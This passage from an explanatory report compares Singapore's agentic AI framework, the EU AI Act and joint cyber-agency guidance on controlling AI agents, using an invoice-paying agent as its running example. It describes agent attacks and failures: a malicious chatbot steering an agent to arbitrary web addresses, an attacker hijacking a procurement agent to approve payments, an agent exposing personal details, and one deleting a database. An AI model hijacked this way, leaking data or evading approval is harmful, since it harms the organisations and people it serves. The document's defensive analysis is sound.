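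One of the framework's case studies shows how much it leaves to companies' judgment. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, proposes fixes for another 30 percent and doesn't touch the riskiest 10 percent. Dayos put access requests in the first group because it rated them low in severity and fully reversible. But someone given access by mistake will still know what they read after the company withdraws that access, so another company could follow the same advice and require an engineer to approve these requests.

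### Making people accountable

Under the framework, a company's leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security staff set protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. A company that buys an agent should also agree with the seller on who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The wholesaler's contracts and the general law, not the framework, determine who bears the loss from a wrong payment.

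IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It lists payments as irreversible, but elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, so the wholesaler has to choose the amount.

A clerk who approves every payment gets about 30 requests per working day. Suppose the wholesaler requires approval only for payments above S$5,000 and the first payment to any account, and that this covers 120 of the 600 invoices. The clerk then gets about six requests a day. But if the other 480 invoices average S$1,000, the agent pays out S$480,000 a month without anyone's approval. A dishonest supplier could also split a large bill into several small ones, so the wholesaler would need to limit each supplier's monthly total.

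IMDA says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and that approvers can be required to write down a reason for high-risk actions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

### Technical controls and the people who use the agent

IMDA wants organisations to test an agent's whole workflow before launch, as well as its final answer. The tests should check whether the agent follows company rules, asks for approval when it should, uses the right tools and copes with errors. An agent may act differently on the same input, so organisations should repeat the tests.

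IMDA does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of tests, but the number of tests matters. If the agent processes 100 test invoices without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At 600 invoices a month, a 3 percent error rate would mean about 18 mistakes a month.

Google and three Singapore government agencies tested a computer-use agent and found problems that they might have missed by checking only whether it finished its tasks. When tested on applications for social assistance, the agent included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. In another test, a chatbot set up to act maliciously sometimes got the agent to open arbitrary web addresses.

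After launch, organisations should expand the agent's use gradually, set alerts for suspicious behaviour and keep logs that nobody can delete. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It later let users run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval, partly to reduce the mental load on the people who approve commands.

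The fourth part of the framework covers end users. Organisations should tell them what the agent can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact when it fails. Employees who work with agents should also learn about common mistakes and keep the skills to do the job by hand. The wholesaler's clerks, for example, would need to know how to process invoices themselves if the agent broke down. IMDA does not specify how much training to provide. It also suggests asking some users to double-check everything an agent tells them, which is hard to reconcile with its view that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale.

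The wholesaler could turn the advice into rules like these:

| Decision | What IMDA asks for | What the wholesaler could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The least access the job needs | Read invoices, orders and delivery notes; pay accounts on file but not add or change them |
| Approval | A person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | A clerk approves payments above S$5,000 and the first payment to any account |
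| Tests before launch | Repeated, realistic tests of the whole workflow | 1,000 old invoices in a copy of the payment system, with added duplicates, false account numbers and prompt injections |
| Monitoring | Gradual rollout, alerts and permanent logs | Start with ten suppliers; stop the agent if it tries to pay an unknown account |
| Responsibility for errors | Named roles inside the company and clear terms with suppliers | The finance director answers for the agent's use, and the IT manager for its limits |

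Terminal 3, a data privacy company in another of IMDA's case studies, uses stricter enforcement for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a credential that limits which records the agent may use and how much it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. The wholesaler could set a similar monthly limit, but it would also need the rule about accounts on file, because a payment to a fraudster could be below the limit.

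### Which agents are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever the companies are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also applies to "deployers", which are organisations in the EU that use such systems at work. If the wholesaler opened a branch in Germany and used the invoice agent there, it would be a deployer.

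Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives hiring, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples. Some systems intended for a listed use are exempt because they pose no significant risk.

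Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice agent would not normally be high-risk, even though it can spend the company's money. The high-risk category covers threats to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's financial losses. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably fall outside it too. The wholesaler's agent could become high-risk if the branch also used it to score the creditworthiness of customers who are private individuals.

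Agents that can do almost any office task are harder to classify, because their status under the Act depends on what the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) intends them for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) normally treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents the system as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. For example, forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications.

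This reading could make many general agents high-risk unless their makers restrict how they market the agents. But it isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Latvia's central bank still listed the guidelines as a draft after the Act's July amendments.

A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. This could happen if the wholesaler bought an agent intended only for invoices and used it to rank job applicants. Dividing the ranking among several agents may not avoid those duties, because the law firm Arthur Cox says the draft guidelines call for assessing linked agentic systems as a whole.

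### Logs, oversight and the duties of deployers

The Act requires much more of a high-risk agent, such as one that ranks job applicants. The system must be able to record events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must cover the events needed to identify risks and monitor how the system works, but for most of these systems the Act doesn't list specific fields. It is therefore unclear whether a log must show how long a recruiter took to approve a rejection.

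The provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the agent's ranking, for example, would lack the necessary authority.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell applicants when they use such a system in decisions about them. For breaches of these duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

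None of this binds deployers yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates that matter for agents:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
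| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Already in force |

The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not delay most transparency duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. If the invoice agent emails a supplier's staff about a missing order number, its provider must therefore make sure the staff know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

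The wholesaler also has to support its staff's AI literacy, whatever the agent's risk class. The original Act required companies to ensure sufficient literacy, but since July they need only take measures to support its development. The EU changed this to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones. A short course for the clerk who approves payments might satisfy the new duty even if the clerk learned little from it.

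### What the cyber agencies advise

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is stricter than Singapore's framework about which tasks to give an agent. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

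Read literally, this would rule out an agent that pays invoices, as well as Terminal 3's payroll agent, which IMDA presents as an example of good practice. IMDA wants organisations to adopt agents with greater confidence, while the cyber agencies put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

The guidance describes a scenario that resembles the wholesaler's plan. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. Because the payments come from a trusted agent, the logs look normal and the company is slow to notice.

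Much of the agencies' advice addresses such an attack:

- Give each agent its own identity and credentials that expire when the job is done.
- Check the agent's authority at every request, instead of relying on an earlier approval.
- Split work between agents with separate roles, and don't let any agent change its own privileges.
- Use only approved tools, and keep agents from writing to the logs.
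- Start with limited access and expand it only as results justify it.

The wholesaler could use one agent to read invoices and another to make payments. An attacker who broke into the first agent would not gain the power to make payments, although a false invoice could still mislead the second.

The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. Claude Code's auto mode is hard to judge against this recommendation, because fixed code sends only some actions to the user. The guidance separately recommends having a second agent check new tasks against policy, much as the automated reviewer does. An organisation could follow both recommendations by adding fixed "ask" rules to auto mode.

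### Whether a human approver is a safeguard

All three texts rely on people to catch an agent's serious mistakes. The experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that people will do this reliably. In one of them, most paid testers approved a dangerous command. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while.

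| Text | The person's role | Response to automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Approves high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Train approvers, and track how often they refuse and how quickly they answer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversees the system and can overrule or stop it | Design the system so that overseers can stay aware of the bias |
| Joint cyber guidance | Approves high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records | None |

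The cyber agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They advise testing whether an agent can get around human approval, but not whether the person approving its requests would notice a bad one.

The Act mentions automation bias, but being aware of the bias is a weak remedy, because a tired recruiter can know about it and still accept the agent's ranking. For remote biometric identification, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for hiring.

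IMDA goes furthest because it tells organisations to measure the approvers, but its two measures, refusal rate and response time, are hard to interpret. If 3 of the clerk's 120 monthly requests should be refused, a careful clerk refuses 2.5 percent and a careless one refuses none. But in a month when the agent makes no mistakes, a careful clerk also refuses none, so a refusal rate of zero doesn't show that the clerk was careless. Response times are hard to interpret because a clerk who knows about the measurement can wait before clicking.

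The wholesaler would learn more by adding ten false invoices a month, with payment on them blocked, and counting how many the clerk catches. This test fits IMDA's advice to audit human oversight regularly, although IMDA doesn't list it.

IMDA warns approvers that the reasoning a model displays may not accurately explain what it did. Yet in one of IMDA's own case studies, the software company Workday shows users its hiring agent's reasoning to help them review the agent's recommendations. The reasoning may help a recruiter decide which facts to check, but the recruiter would still have to check them in the application.

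### What authorities can enforce, and whether organisations comply

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring Singapore's framework or the joint guidance. A customer could make parts of either binding by writing them into a contract, and laws on matters such as data protection still apply to what the agent does.

National authorities in the EU have been able to enforce the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but only in member states that have set them up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). For now they can act on the duties already in force, such as transparency. The draft guidelines also describe an exemption for high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date. A system loses the exemption when its design changes significantly. Makers update agents often, so whether a high-risk agent stays exempt will depend on which updates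 count as significant.

There is little evidence that organisations follow any of this advice. IMDA's case studies show that some companies have adopted parts of the framework, but the studies mostly describe the companies' own work and rarely report failures. Dayos reports that it saved $121,000 a year on software licences but doesn't say how often its agent made mistakes. In another case, the consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights to test whether a property company's agents would reveal data to staff who weren't entitled to it. IMDA's summary doesn't give the result.

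The cyber agencies told organisations in May to replace long-lived credentials with temporary ones, but in August NIST was still warning about agents that carried long-lived tokens.
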